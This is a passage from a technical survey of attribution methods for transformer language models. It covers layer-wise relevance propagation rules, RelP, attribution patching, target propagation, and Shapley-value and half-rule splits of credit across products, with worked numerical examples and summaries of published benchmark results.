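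$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron with a value of 4 and a relevance of 8. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the inputs receive relevances of 6, 4 and −2.

The small constant $\varepsilon$ protects against division by a number close to zero. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the neuron's value is 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ a relevance of 1 is split into 50 and −49. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 halves both shares, so they sum to 0.5 and half of the relevance is lost.

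Biases absorb relevance too, because a bias counts toward $z_j$ but has no earlier node to receive its share. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the input scores add up exactly to the explained logit only if every bias is zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check an implementation.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the LRP rule from a first-order Taylor expansion around a reference input, which is zero for a linear layer. LRP therefore implicitly compares an activation with zero, while activation patching compares it with its value on the counterfactual prompt.

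### Relevance as an altered gradient

LRP needs no special software for linear layers. Write each relevance as an activation times a coefficient, so that $R_j = z_j \rho_j$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the epsilon rule becomes

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\rho_j$$

The division cancels, leaving $\sum_j w_{ij}\rho_j$, the formula backpropagation uses to pass a gradient through a linear layer. In a network with only linear layers, the coefficient $\rho$ would be the gradient, and LRP would be equivalent to gradient times input, which multiplies each activation by its gradient.

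Relevance propagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the nonlinear operations. The researcher rewrites each of these as a linear operation whose multiplier is computed in the forward pass and treated as a constant in the backward pass. This changes the model's gradient but not its output. In PyTorch, it takes one call to `detach`.

Eberle and colleagues had already used this trick in 2023, and Arras and colleagues gave a full set of proofs that it reproduces the LRP rules. The trick is also faster than a toolbox that overwrites the backward function of every layer. It took about half the time on a small BERT model and was about 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

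### Activation functions

For an activation function $g$ applied to a single number $z$, the identity rule passes the relevance of the output to the input unchanged. In the backward pass, this replaces the slope $g'(z)$ with the ratio $g(z)/z$. SiLU is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, so its ratio is the sigmoid of $z$.

The gradient is the slope of the function's tangent at $z$, and the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the same point. For a function with $g(0) = 0$, such as SiLU, the ratio is also the average gradient between 0 and $z$. For a single neuron, the identity rule therefore gives the same result as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, without the extra passes. The gradient and the ratio differ most clearly near $z = -1.28$, where SiLU reaches its minimum. The neuron outputs −0.28 there, but its gradient is zero, so gradient times input would pass no relevance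 back through it.

As an estimate of a patch, the ratio can be better or worse than the gradient, depending on where the patched value lies:

| Input to SiLU, original → patched | Exact change in output | Gradient estimate | Identity-rule estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → −1 | −2.03 | −3.27 | −2.64 |
| 2 → 3 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| −6 → 2 | 1.78 | −0.10 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the neuron is off for the original prompt and turns on after patching. Neither backward signal reflects this change, since both depend only on the original activation. The identity rule therefore does not solve the saturation problem that integrated gradients over prompts addresses.

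### Normalisation

RMSNorm without its learned weights divides each input by the root mean square of all the inputs. For $x = (3, 4)$, the root mean square is $\sqrt{(9 + 16)/2} = 3.536$, so the first output is $3/3.536 = 0.849$. The gradient of that output is $(0.181, -0.136)$. Multiplying each component by its input gives +0.543 and −0.543, which sum to zero.

The sum is zero for any input, because the length of the vector doesn't affect the normalised output. The final normalisation before the logits would therefore cancel all the relevance of the residual stream. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues call this relevance collapse in *RelP* (2025). To prevent it, Ali and colleagues (2022) proposed treating the divisor as a constant, which makes the operation linear. The first input then receives 3/3.536, or 0.849, and the second 0, so the scores add up to the output.

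Conservation holds again, but the scores now answer a different question. The second input does affect the first output, because a smaller second input would shrink the divisor. With the scale frozen, the method asks which input supplied the value and ignores which inputs set the scale. For patching, it depends on the replacement whether that is an improvement:

| $x = (3, 4)$ replaced by | Exact change in first output | Gradient estimate | Frozen-scale estimate |
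|---|---|---|---|
| $(-4, 3)$, same length | −1.98 | −1.13 | −1.98 |
| $(6, 8)$, doubled | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| $(3, 2)$, second entry halved | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 |

Freezing the scale is exact when the two vectors have the same root mean square. Swapping two names in a prompt probably changes the direction of the residual stream far more than its length. That would explain why the rule helps on the residual stream, where Nanda found attribution patching unreliable and suggested the same fix.

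### From relevance to patching

RelP keeps the structure of attribution patching and changes one factor. For a node $u$ and one pair of prompts, the two scores are

$$\text{attribution patching: } \Delta_u^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_u}\right|_{x} \qquad\qquad \text{RelP: } \Delta_u^\top \rho_u(x)$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the change in activation, as before, and $\rho_u(x)$ is the LRP coefficient on the original prompt. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

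An ordinary LRP score would be $a_u(x)^\top \rho_u(x)$, the activation times the coefficient. RelP instead multiplies the coefficient by the change in activation between the two prompts, so a node with the same output on both scores zero, and the scores no longer add up to the metric. If every nonlinear operation were frozen, the scores across a whole layer would add up to the frozen model's change in the metric on the counterfactual prompt. This equals the real change only if the scales and slopes from the original prompt also suit the counterfactual one.

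Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how closely RelP matches activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Each counterfactual prompt swaps the roles of the two names and keeps every other token the same. Using the usual logit difference as the metric, they scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in eight models, and computed the Pearson correlation between the estimated and exact effects. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

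| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
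| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP does better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The gains are large for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, they are substantial only in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2 7B, and the two methods are within about 0.03 of each other in the other six models. The difference is small partly because attribution patching already did well on attention. Attention is also the only component for which the experiment used no special rule, so the ordinary gradient passed through the attention weights and relevance was not conserved there.

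For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the frozen normalisation scale and the identity rule are the only changes to the gradient, so together they account for the whole improvement. The Qwen2 and Gemma models have gated MLPs and also needed the half rule, which splits the credit for a product equally between its factors.

A Pearson correlation ignores overall scale, so estimates that were all exactly double the true values would still give a correlation of 1. It is also sensitive to outliers, so one badly estimated layer with a large effect can make it very low. Attribution patching misjudges the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, for example. The correlation of 0.006 for GPT-2 Large therefore does not imply that every MLP estimate in that model was useless.

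The results for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, are a bigger concern. RelP's best correlation there is 0.622, which means it explains less than 40% of the variance in the exact effects. Qwen2 0.5B reached 0.981 with the same rules, so the model family alone does not explain the drop. With only one model at the 7B scale, we can't tell whether RelP generally gets worse as models get larger.

### The choice of rules

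The gradient is defined the same way for every architecture, but LRP users must choose a rule for each kind of operation. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which applies LRP to models of gene activity, lists a separate set of rules for each of its three architectures. LRP was the most faithful of the methods the paper compared, so the extra work can be worthwhile.

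Transformers need positional encodings, which represent the order of the tokens. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the existing LRP rules for transformers assigned these encodings no relevance. In a model that adds a position vector to each token embedding, the position vector's share was missing from the total, which violates conservation. The paper's solution is to treat each position as a separate input, with further rules for each type of encoding.

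The best rules may also differ between models. Arras and colleagues tested two variants of LRP on about 28,000 sentences in which a model had to choose a singular or plural verb. One variant holds attention weights constant, and the other, AttnLRP, passes relevance through them. They scored each method by how high it ranked the verb's subject among the input tokens, with 1 meaning always first. The constant-weight variant scored 0.71 on GPT-2 Small and 0.53 on Llama 3.2 1B, while AttnLRP scored 0.63 and 0.81. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since most components of the two architectures are similar.

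The same experiment also supports using rules. Gradient times input scored 0.35 on GPT-2 Small, no better than random scores at 0.36. However, the test assumes that a model which gets the verb right relies on the subject. It also covers only input tokens, so it does not show which rules would be best for heads or neurons.

A more basic objection is that LRP scores can depend on how a formula is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. If each product splits its relevance equally between its two inputs, computing $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ gives 2, 3 and 4 relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. The gradients are the same in both cases, and so is the effect of removing any one factor.

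Two networks that use different mechanisms can reasonably receive different scores, because a circuit is a claim about how a model computes its output. This argument is much less convincing when the networks differ only in how they group the same operations.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues accept that choosing rules adds some work for each model. They see the smaller gains on attention as a reason to analyse its gradients more closely and choose rules more carefully. This answers the complaint about effort, but not the complaint that the rules change what is being measured. RelP has a partial defence against that second complaint, because its scores estimate patching effects and anyone can compare them with exact patches. A correlation of 0.97 with patching is useful whatever a frozen scale means in theory. But the check has to be repeated for new models, as the Qwen2 7B results show. If researchers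 start choosing rules by how well they match patching, they will also need to test those rules on separate tasks.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Most LRP software attaches its rules to a model's modules, such as attention blocks or normalisation layers, and new architectures bring new modules. Lee and Millan Arias point out that the toolbox for AttnLRP needs a modified copy of each model it supports. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. PyTorch already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP works backward through that graph.

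The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients, and LRP sometimes needs others. For $c = a + b$, both slopes are 1, so PyTorch does not keep $a$ or $b$, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance of $c$. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backward until it reaches an operation whose output it can recover from stored values. It reruns the forward steps from there to reconstruct $a$ and $b$, then calculates the postponed relevance and propagates it along the backward path already covered.

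DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures. These included Whisper, a speech model, and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. On the image classifier VGG, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 in a test that masks parts of the input in order of relevance, compared with 1.69 for a specialised toolbox. Masking tests like this one evaluate how a method ranks inputs, so they do not show how well DynamicLRP would rank the nodes of a circuit.

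DynamicLRP removes the need for code specific to each model, but someone still has to choose the 47 rules. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. Suppose $a = 5$, $b = -4$ and the sum has a relevance of 1. The epsilon rule gives the terms relevances of 5 and −4, while the absolute-value rule gives them 0.56 and 0.44. Both pairs add up to 1, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. The choice matters a lot in a transformer because the residual stream is one long sum. Under the absolute-value rule, a head that works against the right answer would get positive relevance for doing so.

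### Propagating a target without a counterfactual

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, do without the counterfactual prompt. Their method, LTP, begins with the vector $t$ in the model's output matrix whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the logit of the target token. It carries this vector backward through a linearised copy of each layer:

$$t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{mlp}}^{(l)}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\text{attn}}^{(l)}\big(t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

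Here $g_{\text{mlp}}$ and $g_{\text{attn}}$ propagate the target vector back through the linearised MLP and attention blocks. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the target vector at that point. Scoring every component takes one forward and one backward pass.

LTP is similar to LRP. Its target vector plays the role of the coefficient $\rho$ for a single logit. It freezes the normalisation scale, uses the same ratio for SiLU as the identity rule, and takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP. More importantly, LTP multiplies by a component's output, whereas RelP multiplies by the change in that output between two prompts. RelP therefore gives no credit to a head that writes the same vector for every prompt, while LTP may give it a lot.

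Jantsch and colleagues ranked all heads and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, restored them in that order to an otherwise ablated model, and measured how much of the correct token's probability returned. On factual sentence completion, LTP had a recovery score of 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching. The gap was small on indirect object identification, where LTP scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4. Ranking attention heads by activation size scored higher than both on that task, at 93.1.

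Jantsch and colleagues explain this result by the shape of LTP's curve. A tiny fraction of the components raised the probability above 140% of its normal value, and it fell again as components that oppose the answer were added back. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the score depends both on finding the circuit and on leaving out the components that oppose the answer. They used zero ablation in their tests and did not include RelP among the methods they compared for components.

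Comparing LTP directly with activation patching is more informative. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B on the indirect-object task, LTP's scores correlated at 0.80 with the exact effects from patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect but only 0.39 across all heads, because about 900 heads have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise.

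A method can evidently rank heads quite well without conserving relevance, as LTP does. Its treatment of the softmax works like a bias and absorbs about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer, which would add up to 74% over 32 layers. The measured error in the total at the input averaged 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

The results depend more on how LTP divides credit between factors that are multiplied together. On the factual sentences, its ranking of heads and neurons was best when about 80% of the credit went to the gates, queries and keys, which control what passes through. Its ranking of input tokens was best when 50 to 70% went to the values and up projections, which carry the content. Jantsch and colleagues use an equal split by default.

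## Splitting credit where signals multiply: the Shapley value and the half rule

Three operations in a transformer multiply two signals that both depend on the input. A gated MLP multiplies its gate projection by its up projection. Attention multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting weights by the values. Every attribution method has to split the credit for such a product between its factors, and the choice of split noticeably changed the results of layer-wise target propagation.

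Credit for a product is hard to split because both factors are necessary. If $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, setting either one to zero removes the whole product of 12, so the two effects add up to 24. Gradient times input has the same problem. The slope with respect to $a$ is 4, which gives $3 \times 4 = 12$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is 3, which gives 12 again. Conservation requires the two scores to add up to 12 but doesn't determine how to divide the 12 between them.

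### The Shapley value of a product

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A function $v$ gives the worth of every coalition, meaning every subset of the players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the player raises the worth on joining, over all the orders in which the players could join. With two players there are only two orders, so the first player's share is

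$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\big]$$

As Forré and Jansma (2025) recount in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, four axioms uniquely determine this formula. Efficiency, which is the same as conservation, requires the shares to add up to the worth of the full group minus that of the empty one. Symmetry gives equal shares to players who contribute equally. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of their shares in those two.

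For a product, the players are the factors. A factor inside the coalition has its original value, $a$ or $b$, and a factor outside it has a baseline value, $a'$ or $b'$. The four coalitions are then worth $a'b'$, $ab'$, $a'b$ and $ab$, and the formula gives

$$\phi_a = \frac{(ab' - a'b') + (ab - a'b)}{2} = \frac{(a - a')(b + b')}{2}, \qquad \phi_b = \frac{(b - b')(a + a')}{2}$$

In a product of two factors, each factor's credit is its own change multiplied by the average of the other factor's two values. *MambaLIFT* (2026), an attribution method for a vision model, uses this rule.

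We can also see where the averaging comes from by splitting the total change into parts:

$$ab - a'b' = (a - a')\,b' + (b - b')\,a' + (a - a')(b - b')$$

The first part needs only a change in $a$ and the second only a change in $b$, so each is credited to its own factor. The last part, the synergy, appears only when both factors change. Forré and Jansma write the Shapley value as an equal split of every synergy among its members, $\phi_i = \sum_{U \ni i} w(U)/|U|$, where $w(U)$ is the synergy of the group $U$ and a single player counts as a group of one. The half rule is the special case in which both baselines are zero, so the first two parts vanish, the whole product is synergy, and each factor gets $ab/2$.

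Integrated gradients gives the same shares as the Shapley value for a product of two separate factors. On a straight path from baseline to original, $b$ has an average value of $(b + b')/2$, which is the multiplier in $\phi_a$. The two methods can disagree when one variable enters a product more than once. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the example $x_1 x_2^2$, with both variables moving from 0 to 1. The Shapley value with two players gives each variable half, while the path integral gives $x_1$ one third and $x_2$ two thirds. The Shapley value would also give one third and two thirds if the two copies of $x_2$ counted as separate players, so it is unique only once the players have been chosen.

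### How the rule reached transformers

Relevance propagation began with a less even rule, which Arras and colleagues trace to work from 2017 on recurrent networks. These networks use multiplicative gates to control what they remember. The "signal-take-all" rule passes all the relevance to the factor that carries the content and none to the gate. Ali and colleagues did the same for attention in 2022 by holding the attention weights constant. Any frozen factor receives no credit, including the frozen normalisation scale and the frozen part of SiLU.

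Dividing credit equally between multiplied signals appeared in 2019, in work on customised recurrent networks. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues brought it to transformers as the uniform rule of AttnLRP. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Achtibat and colleagues justified the rule by both Taylor decomposition and Shapley values. Edin and colleagues use the same rule under the name Gradient Norm, and Arora and colleagues call it the half rule.

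Each output of a matrix product is a sum of two-factor products, and the half rule splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors. Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a given entry of their value vectors is 4 at the first position and 8 at the second. The output for that entry is $3 + 2 = 5$. If its relevance is also 5, the two weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the two values, for a total of 2.5 to the weights and 2.5 to the values.

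The rule takes one line of code. Arras and colleagues replace the product $z = z_a z_b$ by

$$\hat z = \tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b + \big[\tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b\big]_{\text{detached}}$$

The two halves add up to the original product, so the model's output does not change. No gradient flows through the detached half, so each factor receives half its usual gradient.

### Why a gated MLP counts double

Arora and colleagues prove that gradient times input needs this correction in a gated MLP. With the nonlinear part of SiLU frozen at a constant vector $s$, the neuron activations for an input $x$ are

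$$h(x) = s \odot W_{\text{gate}}\,x \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x$$

By the product rule, the gradient is the sum of two terms, one with the up projection held fixed and one with the gate projection held fixed. Multiplied by the input, each term equals the full activation:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,x = s \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{gate}}\,x) + s \odot (W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x) = 2\,h(x)$$

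The same result follows from how the MLP scales. Doubling $x$ doubles both projections and quadruples their product, so the frozen MLP is homogeneous of degree 2. By Euler's theorem, a function $f$ that is homogeneous of degree $k$ satisfies $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i = k f(x)$. Here $k = 2$, so halving the gradient restores conservation.

Without the half rule, a path's contribution doubles at each gated MLP it crosses. A path through five of them counts 32 times as much as it should, while a direct path from a head to the logits is counted correctly. Doubling every score equally would leave the ranking unchanged, but this uneven doubling can inflate the scores of early components relative to later ones, because their influence has more MLPs to pass through.

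Edin and colleagues give a numerical example from attention. Let the input be $X = 3$, with a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and the attention score is their product, 180. Setting $X$ to zero reduces the score to zero, so the true change is 180. The gradient of the score with respect to $X$ is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$, so the linear estimate is $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true change. To correct this, Edin and colleagues halve the gradient at all three multiplications in the transformer. Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, so they halve the gradient only at the product in the MLP.

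Both demonstrations compare the original activation with zero. Circuit tracing usually compares two prompts, and the counterfactual activations are rarely zero.

### What halving gets wrong

The next table applies the formulas to an invented example, a product that starts at $3 \times 4 = 12$. Each entry is the original value minus the value after replacement, or an estimate of that difference.

| Factors replaced by | Exact change | Plain gradient | Half rule | Shapley shares, added up |
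|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 1 and 4 (second unchanged) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| 2.9 and 3.9 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.395 + 0.295 = 0.69 |
| −3 and −4 | 0 | 48 | 24 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In the second row, the plain gradient overestimates the effect by 4, the size of the synergy, and halving the gradient underestimates it by 3. When only one factor changes, the gradient is exact, so halving it loses half of the effect. The half rule is also wrong by a factor of about two for small changes. Counterfactual prompts differ from the original as little as possible, so many factors probably change only slightly or not at all.

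The full Shapley rule avoids all these errors because it uses the real baseline. It multiplies the change in $a$ by $(b + b')/2$ instead of $b/2$. Attribution patching already runs the model on both prompts, so the extra values require no additional pass. But the rule is exact only for the product itself, and only if both factors move all the way to their counterfactual values.

A single component seldom moves the factors that far. The input to a product is a sum of the outputs of many heads and MLPs, and one component's output may affect the query much more than the key. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is "too coarse a correction" in such cases, because it assumes that both factors depend fully on whatever the researcher changes.

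How serious this is depends on what the score should measure. Suppose $a = b = 10$, and ten components each contribute 1 to both factors. Removing one component lowers the product from 100 to 81, an effect of 19. The plain gradient gives an estimate of 20 and the half rule gives 10, so the gradient is much closer to the effect measured by patching. But the ten separate effects add up to 190, while removing all ten components lowers the product by only 100, which is exactly the sum of the ten half-rule scores.

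This is a general property of products of sums. Let component $i$ contribute $a_i$ to the first factor and $b_i$ to the second. Its synergy with another component $j$ is $a_i b_j + a_j b_i$, and its own separate part is $a_i b_i$. Splitting each synergy equally gives

$$\phi_i = a_i b_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} (a_i b_j + a_j b_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_i b + a\, b_i)$$

The right-hand side is the half-rule score, so with a zero baseline the half rule gives each component its exact Shapley share of the product, even if the component feeds only one of the factors. This makes it a good way to divide the effect of removing all the components, although it estimates the effect of patching a single component poorly. Faithfulness tests ablate thousands of edges together, so a rule that underestimates single patches could still select good circuits.

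### Removing the rule from GIM

Edin and colleagues tested the half rule as part of GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which combines it with a frozen normalisation scale and a modified softmax gradient. They removed each component in turn and measured how well the remaining method ranked a prompt's input tokens.

The evaluation used two metrics on six classification datasets, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's prediction after removing the tokens with the highest attribution scores, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. On BoolQ with Gemma 2 2B, the full method had a comprehensiveness of 0.59. This fell to 0.09 without the half rule, 0.37 without the frozen scale, and 0.53 without the softmax change.

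The pattern is similar elsewhere. The table gives the average comprehensiveness over the six datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Full GIM | No half rule | No frozen scale | No softmax change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
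| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Removing the half rule lowered comprehensiveness and worsened sufficiency in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. It reduced average comprehensiveness more than either of the other removals did in every model except Llama 3.2 1B. Removing the other two modifications had less consistent effects. Qwen-2.5 3B did better on average without the frozen scale, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B did better without the softmax change.

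This is strong evidence that uncorrected gradients through products distort token rankings, but weaker evidence about circuits. Edin and colleagues chose token attribution because it takes fewer resources to test, and they expect the gains to carry over to circuits because the gradient calculations are the same. But their baseline for tokens was the embedding of a whitespace token, which replaces everything specific to the word. A minimally changed counterfactual prompt leaves most of the input intact, which makes the half rule more likely to underestimate effects. The experiment also removed the rule from all the products at once, so it doesn't show whether the product in the MLP or the two in attention matter more.

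The comparison by Arras and colleagues gives some evidence about attention alone, since neither BERT nor GPT-2 has a gated MLP. As before, the score is higher when a method ranks the verb's subject closer to the top. On BERT-base, AttnLRP, which splits relevance equally between attention weights and values, scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the version that holds the weights constant. On GPT-2 XL, AttnLRP scored lower, 0.66 compared with 0.75, in line with the result for GPT-2 Small. However, AttnLRP also sends relevance back through the softmax, so the equal split may not have caused either result.

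An equal split is not always best in practice. Jantsch and colleagues got their best ranking of heads and neurons with a split of roughly 80–20. Such a split still satisfies conservation, but it violates symmetry when the baseline is zero. With a real counterfactual it could be justified, because the Shapley value gives more credit to a factor that accounts for more of the change. But their method uses no counterfactual, so the result does not show that this is why the uneven split worked best.

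### Products inside products

Splitting credit fairly at each multiplication does not always give a fair split overall. In the earlier example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4, the half rule's shares depend on how the factors are grouped. The Shapley value with all three factors as players gives each factor 8, whatever the grouping. With a zero baseline, the product is zero unless every factor is present, so the whole 24 is a single synergy among the three factors, and the Shapley value divides it equally. Integrated gradients also gives each factor 8, since $\int_0^1 2 \cdot 3t \cdot 4t \; dt = 8$.

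A baseline closer to the original values reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. The second column of results below shows what happens when the two-factor Shapley rule is applied at each step, with a baseline of 1 for every factor.

| Method | Baseline 0 | Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | 6, 6, 12 | 5, 7.5, 10.5 |
| Pairwise, $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | 12, 6, 6 | 6.5, 7.5, 9 |
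| Shapley over three factors, or integrated gradients | 8, 8, 8 | 5.5, 8, 9.5 |

Grouping matters here because the factors pass through different numbers of multiplications. In $(2 \times 3) \times (4 \times 5)$, every factor passes through two, so the half rule gives each a quarter of the credit, the same as the global Shapley value. Transformers are usually unbalanced because the residual stream carries a head's output to a late MLP both directly and through earlier MLPs. A late product may therefore combine a signal that has already passed through a multiplication with one that has not.

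You et al. tested the effect of grouping on a small attention network without a softmax. Its output is a product of queries, keys and values, which can be computed as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$. They trained the network to recognise handwritten digits to 85% accuracy, then computed pixel attributions for both versions with the same weights. The two versions give the same output for every image, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 1 for integrated gradients and for the effect of removing one pixel at a time.

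A method can pass the grouping test and still fail to predict the effects of interventions. Integrated gradients was consistent, but its correlation with the effects of removing single pixels was −0.37 for both versions. AttnLRP's correlation was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other.

In a standard transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so there is only one way to group them. If we leave aside what happens at the softmax, halving twice gives the value half of the credit and the query and key a quarter each. These shares still depend on the order of the operations, not on how much each signal matters in a particular head.

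You and colleagues suggest treating a larger attention block as a single unit when propagating relevance. Dividing credit within such a block would require Shapley values for more than two factors, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added factor. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) presents a fast algorithm for computing these values for products of many factors and for weighted sums of such products. A full transformer does not have this form, because it applies other nonlinear functions between its multiplications.

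### Measuring the shares of query, key and value

An attention head has only three inputs to compare, the query, key and value, so computing their Shapley values directly takes little computation. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat these inputs as the players. For each of the eight coalitions, they run the head with the members' activations from the original prompt and the others' from the counterfactual one. They score the result by how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the two answers. To get this direction, they run each answer token through the model on its own and subtract one final-layer vector from the other.

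Writing $S_{QK}$ for the score when the query and key come from the original prompt, and likewise for the other coalitions, the query's share is

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[S_Q - S_\varnothing] + \tfrac{1}{6}\,[S_{QK} - S_K] + \tfrac{1}{6}\,[S_{QV} - S_V] + \tfrac{1}{3}\,[S_{QKV} - S_{KV}]$$

Each weight is the fraction of the six possible orders in which the query joins at that point. The scores below are invented and describe a head whose key contributes nothing to the difference between the prompts.

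| From the original prompt | none | Q | K | V | Q, K | Q, V | K, V | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The query receives 3.5, the value 2.5 and the key 0, which add up to the full score of 6. The half rule would also give an unchanged key zero, since circuit tracing multiplies by the change in activation. But it would still halve the gradient where the query and key are multiplied, so the query would lose part of its credit. The measured shares avoid this loss, and they include the effect of the softmax without a linear approximation.

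Saurez and colleagues use the shares to weight the edges into a head. For each channel, they calculate what fraction of the relevant signal comes from each earlier component, then combine the three fractions according to the head's Shapley values. An edge that mainly supplies keys therefore gets little weight if the head's contribution depends on its query.

On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, the name mover heads depended mostly on their queries. This agrees with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, in which earlier heads change where the name movers attend from the last position. The heads that pass on this signal depended mostly on their keys.

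The resulting circuits were close in faithfulness to those from edge attribution patching. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, their faithfulness differed from 1 by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for attribution patching, and both methods scored 0.02 in Llama 3.2 1B. Saurez and colleagues did not compare their weights with equal ones, so we can't tell from these scores how much the Shapley values contributed. They also considered only the last token position and ignored normalisation. A Shapley value for a head covers one step of the computation, so multiplying these shares along a path through several heads can cause the same problem as halving at successive products.

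## Attention patterns and the influence that tracing can miss

The queries, keys and softmax of an attention head set how much it reads from each position, while the values and the output matrix set what it copies from there. Let $x_k$ be the residual stream at position $k$, and let $W_{OV}$ combine the value and output projections. The head's output at position $q$ is then

$$o_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,x_k, \qquad A_{qk} = \mathrm{softmax}_k(a_{qk}), \qquad a_{qk} = \frac{(W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

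where $a_{qk}$ is the attention score, $A_{qk}$ is the attention weight and $d$ is the length of the query vector. The output is linear in the values. The queries and keys affect it only through a product and a softmax, and tracing methods disagree about what to do with that path.

### Freezing the attention weights

The simplest option is to record the attention weights in the forward pass and treat them as constants in the backward pass. The head then becomes a fixed linear map, and the contributions of earlier components through it add up exactly. Ali and colleagues, in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), introduced this rule to restore conservation, which gradient times input violates in attention heads. Relevance flows back to each position in proportion to what the head copied from it:

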